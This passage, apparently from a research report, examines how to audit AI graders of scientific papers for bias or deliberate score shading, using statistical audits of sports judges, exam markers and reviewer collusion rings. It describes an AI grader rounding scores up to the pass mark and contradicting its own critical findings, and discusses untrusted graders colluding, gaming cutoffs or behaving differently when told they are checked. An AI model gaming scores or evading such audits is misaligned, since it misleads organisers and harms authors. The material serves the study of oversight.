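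Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o, now an old model, write complete reviews of ICLR 2025 papers. Compared with human reviewers, it appeared to favour AI-assisted papers by an extra 0.625 points, but the gap vanished among accepted papers. The model gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, and a grader that can't distinguish good papers from bad will appear to favour the weaker group. Human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers about a point lower than other papers, so a grader that gave every paper in the study a 6.5 would appear to favour AI-assisted papers by about a point.

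### Random assignment of graders

Lenient reviewers may be more inclined to use AI. Random assignment removes that difference between users and non-users, but comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the organisers of ICML 2026 randomly assigned reviewers during the conference's review process, with 1,008 under a ban on AI and 912 under a policy that allowed limited use. All of them had been willing to work under either policy. Among 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to +0.071.

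That result gives a precise estimate of the policies' effect but a much less precise one of the effect of AI use, because many reviewers ignored the ban. A text classifier judged 48% of sampled reviews under the ban to be human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. If the policies affected scores only through this difference of about 13 percentage points in the share of reviews with AI-written text, the interval would still allow an effect of about half a point for each such review. The result is also an average over all papers, so it could hide opposite effects on different kinds of paper.

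An auditor of AI graders has an easier job because the organiser decides which papers each model grades. If two graders share the work, the organiser can assign papers at random or have both grade every paper.

### Adjusting for a poor measure of quality

Auditors often can't compare scores of the same paper and have to adjust for quality statistically. The obvious method is a regression that predicts the grader's score from some measure of quality and the paper's group. If the measure contains random error, the adjustment is incomplete. For a grader whose scores track quality point for point, the regression gives

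apparent bias = real bias + (1 − reliability) × (quality of the group − quality of the rest)

where reliability is the share of the variation in the measure, within each group, that reflects real quality. The NeurIPS experiment suggests a reliability of about 0.575 for the average of a four-person committee. The table uses that figure.

| Quality of the group | Real bias towards the group | Apparent bias after adjustment |
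|---|---|---|
| 1 point below the rest | none | −0.43 |
| 1 point below the rest | +0.5 | +0.08 |
| 1 point above the rest | −0.5 | −0.08 |

In the first row, the adjustment shows a penalty where none exists. In the other two, it hides almost all of a half-point bias. Adding papers doesn't fix these errors, because they come from the measure. With a single reviewer, whose reliability was about 0.25, three-quarters of the quality difference would remain after the adjustment.

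Subtracting the reference score from the grader's score avoids this problem, since random errors in the reference average out. But a compressed scale can still look like bias. If a fair grader halves every difference in quality, subtraction will show half a point of favouritism towards a group that is 1 point weaker, while the regression will show a penalty of about 0.2 points. If the grader compresses the scale and the reference has only random errors, the real bias lies between the two results. An auditor can calculate both, and has much better evidence of bias if both are positive or both are negative.

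Sorting papers by quality requires similar care. Sunkavalli found that, on average, the AI graders scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this difference was inevitable, because when one score is extreme, a second is usually more moderate. The English essays each had two human raters, so Sunkavalli could sort by one rater's score and compare the AI graders with the other's. An auditor studying papers near the cutoff needs two independent reference scores for the same reason.

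Adjusting for a measure of quality can hide a bias if the same bias affected that measure. Suppose a grader lowers both the novelty score and the overall score of papers on a disfavoured topic. If the auditor adjusts the overall scores for the grader's novelty scores, the papers will seem to have scored low because they were unoriginal, and most of the penalty will disappear from the results.

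## What statistical audits of human judges have caught and missed

Statisticians have looked for shaded scores among human judges for decades. They found shading in sport and school exams, where they knew in advance who would gain or where the pass mark lay. Rings of reviewers who trade favours at scientific conferences have been much harder to find.

### Favouritism and vote trading in winter sports

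Five judges mark the style of each ski jump. If one of them comes from the jumper's country, an auditor can subtract the average of the other four marks from that judge's mark. This cancels out the quality of the jump, so a consistent surplus over many jumps suggests favouritism. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) found that judges in winter sports score athletes from their own countries higher than other judges do.

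In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski later confirmed the favouritism in ski jumping across all World Cup, World Championship and Olympic competitions from 2010/11 to 2016/17. Science Norway reports a bias of 0.22 points for one country's judges, compared with a standard deviation of only 0.3 in the marks for a single jump. The University of Amsterdam's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) reports that the bias is at least 0.3 points and can change almost 20% of final rankings.

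The comparison within a panel assumes that the other judges are neutral. An auditor can check this by comparing the marks they give an athlete with and without a compatriot on the panel. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) reports that in ski jumping, the other four judges lowered their marks slightly, which cancelled the compatriot's help, while in figure skating, the other judges raised theirs.

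Two invented examples show how this distorts the simple test. Suppose a ski-jumping judge adds 0.4 points for a compatriot and each of the other four takes off 0.1. The gap between that judge and the others is 0.5 points, yet the jumper gains nothing. Now suppose one of nine skating judges adds 0.3 for a compatriot and each of the other eight adds 0.1. The gap is only 0.2 points, but the nine marks rise by a total of 1.1, including 0.8 from the other judges.

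Zitzewitz attributes the skating pattern to vote trading, in which judges support one another's athletes. Skaters benefited from having compatriots on the panels of other events, which a shared taste in skating can't easily explain. The statistics didn't identify any particular deal. The best-known case became public in 2002 because a French judge said her federation had pressured her to favour a Russian pair, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions*.

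The ski-jumping result is less settled. Krumer and colleagues found no significant change in the other judges' scores when a jumper had a compatriot on the panel. If the other judges don't compensate, the jumper benefits from the compatriot's help.

Judges also adapted to whoever controlled their careers. The international ski federation chose the least biased judges for the Olympics, whereas in skating, national federations chose the most biased. Ski-jumping judges showed less favouritism at minor competitions, apparently to protect their chance of selection, so an audit of minor events alone would have underestimated their favouritism at the Olympics.

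After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union enlarged its panels and made scoring more objective. It also stopped revealing which judge gave which score, and altered old score sheets online to hide this information. The union argued that secrecy would let judges break a deal without their partners knowing, but Zitzewitz found that the biases grew by about 20%. The other reforms happened around the same time, so secrecy may not account for all of the increase.

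The union also began dropping the scores of three randomly chosen judges out of 12. This moves the average by about a sixth of the spread between judges, and in one case it changed who won a medal. Outsiders who know a panel's members can still test whether skaters do better when a compatriot is on it, but they can't trace the difference to a particular judge without the individual scores.

### Gymnastics judges and noise that depends on quality

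In gymnastics, a panel of typically five to seven judges follows a detailed rulebook to mark the execution of each routine from 0 to 10. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) analysed marks from 21 competitions between 2013 and 2016, including the Rio Olympics, and measured each judge's error against the panel's median mark. Judges agreed much more closely about excellent routines than about mediocre ones. In men's artistic gymnastics, the standard deviation of a judge's error was 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 and 0.09 for one worth 9.5, so an error of 0.2 points is ordinary for the weaker routine but suspicious for the stronger one.

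Judges also differ in skill. A single threshold would flag careless judges constantly and careful ones never, although a careful judge can be dishonest. Mercier and Heiniger therefore scale the threshold to each judge's record and flag a mark when

distance from the median > 2 × typical error at that quality × judge's own error rate

An average judge has an error rate of 1. For a routine worth 9.0, where the typical error is 0.15 points, a judge with a rate of 0.6 is flagged for an error of 0.18 points, while one with a rate of 1.5 is flagged only at 0.45. The rule flags about 5% of marks. A flag does not prove cheating, since the judge may have made an honest mistake or been right when the rest of the panel was wrong.

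The researchers tested for national bias separately. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, modelled each mark as

panel median + (judge's severity + bonus for a compatriot) × typical error + noise

Judges in men's artistic gymnastics gave only 909 of their 46,748 marks to compatriots, but that was enough to measure the bonus they gave them. The table shows this bonus as a multiple of the typical error.

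| Discipline | All gymnasts | Top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30, not significant |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 0.04, not significant | 0.08, not significant |
| Trampoline | −0.05, not significant | 0.02, not significant |

For a male finalist whose routine is worth 9.0, the bonus is about 0.1 points, the smallest step on the scale. If errors follow a normal curve, a bonus of 0.43 typical errors raises the share of marks the rule flags only from about 5% to about 7%. But the average over 909 marks was 13 standard errors from zero.

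Heiniger and Mercier found no sign that judges marked down their compatriots' closest rivals. Nor could they usually tell whether a bias was intentional.

The researchers' evidence about individual judges is weaker. Some judges gave compatriots bonuses two to three times the typical error, and the researchers suggest that these judges should probably never judge again. But they tested judges one at a time and describe no correction for the number tested. An auditor would need about 42 of a judge's marks for compatriots to have an 80% chance of detecting a bonus of average size (0.43). A judge with only one or two such marks may simply have disagreed with the panel, and the researchers recommend a video review in these cases.

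A national average can't replace an assessment of individual judges. In men's artistic gymnastics, South Korean judges had an average bonus of 0.71 and Dutch judges −0.12, but both countries had good and bad judges.

To measure the effect on results, Heiniger and Mercier removed every mark that a judge had given to a compatriot. This changed the ranking in 42% of the all-around finals, where gymnasts compete on every apparatus, but changed the medal positions only once. The 42% includes some noise, because removing any mark from a panel can reorder close competitors. The study doesn't report how often removing a neutral judge's mark would have changed the ranking.

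The project also tested the reference judges, whom the federation picked by hand and gave extra power to correct the panel. They were no more accurate than ordinary judges. Mercier and Heiniger recommended removing that power, and the federation's technical coordinator proposed doing so.

### Exam scores just above the pass mark

New York's high school students must pass the Regents exams to graduate, and for years teachers at their own schools marked the papers. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) uses a series of reforms to study how teachers inflated the scores and how this affected students.

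The main evidence comes from a bunching test, which looks for too many scores just above a cutoff and too few just below it. It needs no reference scores. In outline, an auditor

1. counts how many exams received each score
2. marks off the scores close enough to the cutoff for a grader to have moved an exam across it
3. fits a smooth curve to the counts outside that range and extends it across the range, to estimate the counts under honest grading
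4. compares the real counts with the curve on each side of the cutoff.

Suppose the pass mark is 65 and the curve gives these invented figures.

| Scores | Expected exams | Actual exams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | 5,000 | 3,000 | −2,000 |
| 65–69 | 5,200 | 7,200 | +2,000 |

The shortage below the cutoff matches the surplus above it, as it should if graders moved exams from one side to the other. They inflated 2,000 of the 5,000 exams that belonged just below, or 40%. Chance alone would typically change a count of 5,000 by about √5,000 ≈ 71. Ignoring any error in the curve, the number of expected exams below the cutoff that gives 80% power is roughly

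(2.8 / share inflated)²

Detecting inflation takes about 49 exams if graders inflate 40% of them, and 784 if they inflate 10%. The test can show that somebody inflated scores without showing which exams were affected.

Innocent causes can also produce bunching. Students who fail may retake an exam until they pass, so Dee and colleagues used only first attempts. The charts that convert raw points to final scores also create spikes, which the researchers allowed for. Students couldn't aim for exactly 65 because only graders saw the charts.

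Dee and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below the cutoffs in core subjects, or about 6% of all tests. The share of marginal scores inflated ranged from 24% at a school near the low end to almost 60% at one near the high end.

One rule may have caused some of this bunching without anyone intending it. Schools had to mark maths and science exams again if they scored between 60 and 64, but not if they scored between 65 and 69. Suppose an honest second marking typically changes a score by 2 points. About 16% of exams at 63 would then rise to a pass, while exams at 66 would not be marked again and so could not drop to a fail. The rule can't explain all of the bunching, because it appeared in every subject, not only maths and science.

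The reforms helped separate the causes. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking exams just below the cutoffs, and the manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the exams at central sites, and the manipulation disappeared.

Dee and colleagues concluded that many teachers inflated scores to spare students the consequences of failing. Pass rates also affected schools' official ratings, but the study found that this incentive didn't explain the pattern. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10.

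### Collusion rings in peer review

At many computer science conferences, authors also review papers, and they bid for the ones they want to review. Members of a collusion ring bid for one another's papers, then give them favourable reviews. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could detect a ring from the bids alone.

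Nobody has a reliable record of how real collusion rings behave, so the researchers added artificial ones to two datasets. One contained real bids from a 2021 conference with 526 papers and 596 reviewers, and the other contained synthetic bids for 2,446 papers. The researchers assumed the original bids were honest. They varied how many of one another's papers the colluders bid for and ran established algorithms that search for unusually dense groups of bids.

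Even when 10 colluders bid for all of one another's papers, the group named by the best algorithm overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. Overlap here is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either, so an algorithm that named 10 people, 5 of them in the ring, would score 5 out of 15, or 33%. Undetected colluders could get assigned to as many as 30% of the other members' papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

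Honest reviewers also form dense groups, perhaps because people in a small field want to read one another's work. The algorithms sometimes failed even when the ring was larger than any honest group with equally dense bidding. In the real dataset, 398 reviewers had written papers, and they could form more than ten billion billion different groups of 10. In skating, by contrast, the researcher knew from the judge's nationality which skater to check.

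The result applies only to methods that use bids and authorship. Jecmen and colleagues suggest adding other information, such as how closely a paper matches a reviewer's own work, which might explain an honest bid. They also warn that a false accusation could damage a reviewer's reputation or cause a paper to be unfairly rejected.

### AI graders compared with human judges

The successful audits relied on knowing who was likely to benefit or where the cutoff was. The sports audits also had several judges' marks for the same performance, while the exam audit relied on the expectation that unaltered scores would be spread smoothly. All the audits had enough scores to average out the noise.

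An auditor might wait years for 42 suitable marks from one gymnastics judge, but an AI model can grade 42 papers in an afternoon. The auditor can also have the model regrade the same papers to measure the noise in its scores directly for each kind of paper, whereas the gymnastics researchers had to estimate noise from four years of competitions.

The gymnastics federation can track some judges for decades, however, while an AI grader's record may lose its value with the next update.

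Copies of one model are also a poor substitute for a panel of judges. In men's artistic gymnastics, only about 2% of the marks came from judges from the gymnast's own country, so the other judges usually had no national reason to favour the gymnast. Copies of a model share its biases, and different models sometimes share biases too, so the gymnastics test could miss a bias however many papers the models graded.

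The likely beneficiary of an untrusted AI grader's shading is also harder to identify, because the grader's aims aren't public the way a sports judge's nationality is. Even with people, the obvious guess can be wrong, as it was about the teachers' motives.

A bunching test works only if the grader knows or can guess a fixed cutoff and scores on a fine enough scale. Scores that are nearly all a 6 or a 7, like GPT-4o's in the study by Sharma and colleagues, leave no smooth curve to fit. A grader that lowers every score on one topic produces no bunching at the cutoff. If the scale is fine enough, an auditor can have the model grade the same papers again with a different stated cutoff, which was impossible with the Regents exams. If the surplus of scores moves with the cutoff, the auditor no longer needs the smooth curve. Regrading only the papers that narrowly missed can create bunching even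 with an honest grader, so the organiser has to avoid it.

Collusion between AI graders may leave less evidence than collusion between people, because copies of a model that share an aim don't need to return favours, as skating judges did, or get assigned to the right papers, as conference reviewers did. Both of those activities left patterns outside the scores.

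## Acting on an audit result and reducing the grader's discretion

When an audit finds a bias, the auditor still doesn't know whether the grader is shading its scores. How likely that is depends partly on how common shading is, which nobody has measured.

### How often a flagged grader is shading

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 graders shade. A test detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, so it flags 80 shading graders and 45 honest ones. The share of flagged graders that are shading is

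80 / (80 + 45) = 64%

If only 10 of the 1,000 graders shade their scores, the same test flags 8 of them and about 50 honest graders, so the share of flagged graders who shade falls to 14%. An auditor who runs many tests on each grader without correcting for the number of tests will flag more honest graders and lower that share further.

This calculation assumes that honest graders fail only by chance. Some will have a real bias from their training, and the test will detect that too. Suppose 90 of the 900 honest graders have a learned bias as large as the shading, and the auditor uses new papers to retest every grader that failed.

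| Kind of grader | Number | Fail once | Fail twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Honest, with a learned bias | 90 | 72 | 58 |
| Honest, with no bias | 810 | 41 | 2 |

Repeating the audit removes nearly all the failures caused by chance. About 98% of the graders that fail twice have a real bias, but only 52% are shading scores, and further repeats cannot raise that share above 53%.

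### Follow-up tests that separate the explanations

Other tests can narrow down the cause of a score gap. If the auditor can change only the suspected feature, such as an author's name, any gap that remains can't come from a difference in quality between the groups.

The auditor can also change the instructions and the rating scale. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate how toxic or positive several hundred sentences were, using four scales and three levels of prompt detail. They converted the ratings to a 1-to-7 scale and compared them with human ratings. When the models rated toxicity from −3 to 3, their ratings averaged 0.31 points too high, probably because zero suggests "neutral" instead of a midpoint. Longer prompts reduced the error. If a grader's bias against a topic appears on only one scale or only under vague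 instructions, that scale or wording is a likely cause.

Comparing model versions helps show when a bias began. If it first appears after an update, that suggests something the developer changed caused it. If models from several companies all show the same gap, similar training data or a biased reference is a more likely explanation than one grader's private aim, though graders that shared an aim would produce the same result.

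The most informative test for shading may be to grade similar papers with and without telling the grader that experts will check its scores. If the grader is honestly misreading tables, it should do so in both conditions. A scoring gap that disappears only when the grader is told of the check is harder to explain as an honest mistake, although some graders change their verdicts in response to almost any stated consequence. This result would not prove a motive, but it would justify suspending the grader during an investigation.

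### Four responses to a measured bias

An organiser doesn't have to settle the cause before acting, because a learned bias costs authors as many places as a deliberate one.

**Subtracting the bias** is the easiest response. If a grader's estimated penalty on one topic is 0.5 points, the organiser adds 0.5 points to the score of each paper on that topic. With the standard error of 0.18 points from the earlier example, the true penalty could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.85 points. Even if the average correction is right, individual scores can still be wrong. If the grader took one point off every second paper on the topic, adding 0.5 to all of them would leave half the papers 0.5 points too low and the rest 0.5 points too high.

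Subtraction also assumes that the bias stays constant. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, changing only the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points out of 7. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an AI judge of code quality whose instructions he had tuned on 15 software directories. The judge matched the human experts' scores 80% of the time on those 15, but matched the reference labels on only 52% of the full set of 54. Part of that drop may come from the labels, since another model had produced 39 of them. An untrusted grader that learned of a correction could also shade its scores by more.

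Tuning a grader to match the reference can go wrong in other ways. In an early prototype of Wahi's system, an automated optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer had the required format, so the scoring software silently entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. This constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The system therefore selected the broken version, and a person found the mistake.

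**Widening the uncertainty** means treating scores near the cutoff as ties, for example by drawing lots. This is a reasonable response to noise but a poor one to bias, because the wider range is still centred on the biased score. If a paper's quality is exactly at a cutoff of 6.5 and the noise in its score has a standard deviation of 1 point, a half-point penalty lowers its chance of acceptance from 50% to 31%. Accepting every paper that scores above 7 and a random half of those between 6 and 7 raises the penalised paper's chance only to 33%.

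**Sending papers near the cutoff to human experts** deals with bias directly, since the experts' scores replace the grader's, but it fails if the experts share the bias. It doesn't require an exact estimate of the bias, but the band of rescored papers has to be wide enough. If experts rescore everything between 6 and 7, then ignoring noise, a half-point penalty can't push a paper that deserves to pass below 6, but a larger penalty can. A grader with access to the band's limits could score chosen papers just below it, so the organiser should keep the limits secret and also have experts rescore a random sample of papers from outside the band.

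**Replacing the grader** removes a bias peculiar to one model, but not a bias that came from training data both models share. It also brings in the new model's own biases, so the new grader needs its own audit. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the choice of model affected ratings more than the prompt or the scale did. *Research Analysis*, an informal analysis of three AI reviewers, found average scores of 2.3, 4.2 and 3.0 on a six-point scale. A venue with a fixed cutoff would accept far more papers if it replaced the harshest of these reviewers with the most lenient.

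If an organiser suspects a penalty on one topic, expert review near the cutoff is usually the safest of the four options. Subtraction works better for a steady severity across all topics, which the organiser can easily measure and keep remeasuring.

### An AI grader that rounded up to the pass mark

All these responses leave the grader free to choose its scores, but an organiser can also reduce that freedom. One experiment shows why this may be necessary even for a grader that finds most of the serious problems.

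In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the research paper with an "agent-native research artifact", a package of files that AI agents can check. It contains the claims, the code, the raw results and a record of what the researchers tried, including the dead ends. An AI grader called the Rigor Auditor reads the package without running any code. It lists problems, labels each by severity from "suggestion" to "critical", scores the package from 1 to 5 on six dimensions and gives an overall grade based mainly on the average score.

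To test the grader, Liu and colleagues made 23 packages from machine learning papers and planted five errors in each.

| Planted error | Found, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| A claim that cites an experiment that does not exist | 23 |
| A narrow result restated as a universal one | 23 |
| A claim for an approach that the record marks as a dead end | 23 |
| A main claim with no statement of what would disprove it | 21 |
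| An experiment linked to a claim that does not exist | 5 |

The grader found 95 of the 115 errors, but its scores did not reflect them. In 17 of the 23 cases, it rounded its reported average up just enough to clear the line for acceptance. For example, if the line were 3.7, six scores that averaged 3.67 would fail, but the same scores reported as 3.7 would pass. (These figures are invented.)

In 22 cases, a claim contradicted the record and the grader labelled it critical, but still gave the package a 3 or 4 on the dimension that covers such contradictions. The rubric prescribed a 1 or 2.

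Liu and colleagues describe both problems as known weaknesses of AI judges, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the grader had an aim of its own. The pattern resembles the one produced by the New York teachers who moved exam scores just over the pass mark. An auditor who read only the written findings would have missed the grader's pattern.

### Findings from the model, verdict by rule

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model should produce findings rather than grades, and that software should calculate the verdict from the findings. They plan to make this change in the next version of their system and haven't yet reported a test of it. To illustrate with an invented rule, suppose every dimension starts at 5, a major finding takes off 1 point, a critical finding caps the dimension at 2, and a package fails if any dimension is below 3. The 22 packages with a critical finding would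 then all fail, and the grader would have no average to round.

The grader would still decide which problems to list and how severe to call them. It could leave out a flaw in a favoured paper, or downgrade a critical flaw to major. If it had access to the rule that three major findings lead to rejection, it could label a minor problem major to reach three.

A thorough grader can also look harsh. The later version of Claude Opus in Guo's study listed more than twice as many weaknesses per paper as the earlier one, and most of them were accurate. A rule that counted weaknesses would reject more papers after the update even though the research hadn't changed.

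The remaining discretion is easier to audit, however. Each finding refers to a particular claim and quotes the evidence, so a person can show when it is false. Planted errors can reveal whether the grader leaves out findings selectively. If it reports 80% of planted errors on most topics but 60% on a favoured one, a test with about 79 planted errors in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

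Ordinary software can take over some checks completely. The grader missed most of the experiments with broken links because it worked through the package claim by claim and never listed all the experiments. A short program can list them all reliably, and Liu and colleagues recommend using one.

Wahi uses a similar principle in his system, where a failed mechanical check blocks a change even if the AI judge approves it. This protects against scores that are too high, but a check that can only reject work can't help good research that the grader scored too low. An organiser worried about both errors also needs a way to have low-scoring papers reconsidered, such as an appeal to a human expert.

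### Hidden names, detailed rubrics and reasons before scores

A grader can't use information it doesn't have. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* describes a grader that scored 57,455 biology preprints without seeing the authors' names, institutions or countries. For almost 3,000 that journals later published, its scores correlated positively with journal rank, though some low-scoring papers reached high-ranking journals and some high-scoring ones did not. A grader can therefore give informative scores without knowing who wrote the work, but the correlation doesn't rule out bias, since the journals may share the grader's preferences.

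Organisers can just as easily withhold from the grader what a score will be used for. Neither measure hides the topic, and a model may still recognise its own work from the ideas in it.

Detailed rubrics have a mixed record. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, prompts with explicit scoring principles and examples reduced the average bias in toxicity ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points, but made almost no difference to ratings of how positive a sentence was. The models also judged whether 600 answers to difficult questions were correct, given the right answers. Detailed prompts reduced their leniency, measured as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer, by 28.9 percentage points. The judges were right 96.5% of the time, so each made about 21 errors, and the reduction amounts to roughly six verdicts out of 600.

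Wahi spent four rounds trying to improve a rubric by tightening definitions, adding rules that capped the score for known defects and asking for step-by-step checks, but exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. In the next round he left the rubric unchanged and had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after. Agreement rose to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points out of 5.

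His explanation is that a language model that states a score first will then write reasons to justify it. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% amounts to five of 54 directories, and most of the reference labels came from a model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that having a model reason less before its verdict changed neither accuracy nor leniency, although their task was easier.

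Putting reasons first also won't stop a grader that has already chosen the score, but it gives the auditor another test. A second reader sees only the reasons and guesses the score. If the grader's actual scores on one topic are consistently lower than the guesses, its reasons don't explain the difference.

### What rules leave out

Rules favour qualities that a grader can check. A grader may find no faults in a careful repetition of a known experiment, but may record several for missing baselines in a study of an unusual idea that has no earlier work to compare it with. A strict rule would then score the repetition higher, even though it is the duller study.

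AI graders' strengths may make this worse. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) notes that authors and committee members in the AAAI pilot rated AI reviews above human ones at identifying technical errors. Biswas and colleagues, who reported on the pilot, found that the most frequent complaint in the survey's written comments was the AI's weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact. If a venue gives more weight to the criteria its grader judges well, originality will gradually count for less.

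Liu and colleagues leave significance, novelty and taste to human reviewers. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, goes further. People would read only a short brief and judge whether the work is worthwhile, machines would check the experimental record, and a paper would have to pass both. Critics could say that this rewards exciting pitches. Kostakos replies that a brief would fail the machine's check if its claims didn't trace back to a sound record. He accepts that "worthwhile" is subjective, but argues that reviewers already judge by taste while calling it soundness, and that open judgements are easier to contest.

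The division limits what an untrusted grader can do, because the grader no longer scores the qualities on which honest experts disagree most. But it leaves those decisions to people, who disagree widely and have biases too. It also saves less human effort than full automation would.

Whoever writes a rubric decides what counts as good research. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who set up AI judges, including what the criteria miss, whose values they embed and how the final score is calculated. An organiser who can't answer these will struggle to tell a grader's bias from a preference written into the rubric.

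### The case that AI reviews are already better

Leaving the hardest judgements to people makes sense only if people are better at them than AI graders. But King and Worthington claim in their October 2026 paper that AI reviews now beat reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics comments on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. For each of 124 papers, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one review using the human reviewers' guidelines and another using a purpose-built prompt and web access.

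GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews and, according to Times Higher Education, chose the AI review as better overall in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals compared 10 randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

The AI judge's result is weaker support than 100% suggests, because a judge that simply favored AI-written text would produce the same figure. To guard against this, King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. Rewriting addresses style, but two models may also rate the same kinds of points highly.

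The editors' verdicts are therefore the better evidence, but there are few of them. If each editor judged all 10 pairs, 87% corresponds to 26 of 30 judgements. Treating these as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 95%. The true uncertainty is larger because the judgements concern only 10 papers. Even so, the editors clearly favoured the AI reviews of those papers.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. The team behind CMU Paper Reviewer, a Carnegie Mellon University tool, used a harder test, comparing an older model, GPT-5.2, with the best of several human reviewers. They report that the model matched or exceeded the top-rated reviewer on 48.6% of papers. King and Worthington themselves cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which two editors rated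 AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Length may explain part of the AI's advantage. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns raised by human reviewers than a single human review did, but most of this lead disappeared after adjusting for length.

The evidence is strongest for finding errors. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports a preprint in which Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors planted in medical papers for a 2008 study. The human reviewers in that study found 27%. The computer scientist Nihar Shah called the comparison somewhat unfair because a model keeps checking. The reviewers weren't told to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first fatal one.

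The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls King and Worthington's paper provocative but overclaimed. Musgrave also presents the broader criticism that AI review with fixed prompts would lock in whichever idea of good research was dominant when they were written. King and Worthington share some of this concern, warning that AI reviews could push science towards conventional conclusions. They did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers or what would happen if every journal used them.

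One proposal is for some journals to stop using human reviewers routinely. An editor would read the paper, an AI review produced with the journal's official prompt, and the author's reply, and could also request an AI review from a private prompt or a human review. A private prompt makes it harder for authors to write for the grader, but if the same model produces both reviews, they may share its biases. The plan would also remove most of the human judgements that could be used to audit the model. A journal that adopted it could still pay for blind human scores on a random sample of papers. With one reviewer per paper, detecting a gap of half a point out of 10 between two groups takes about 330 papers in each group.
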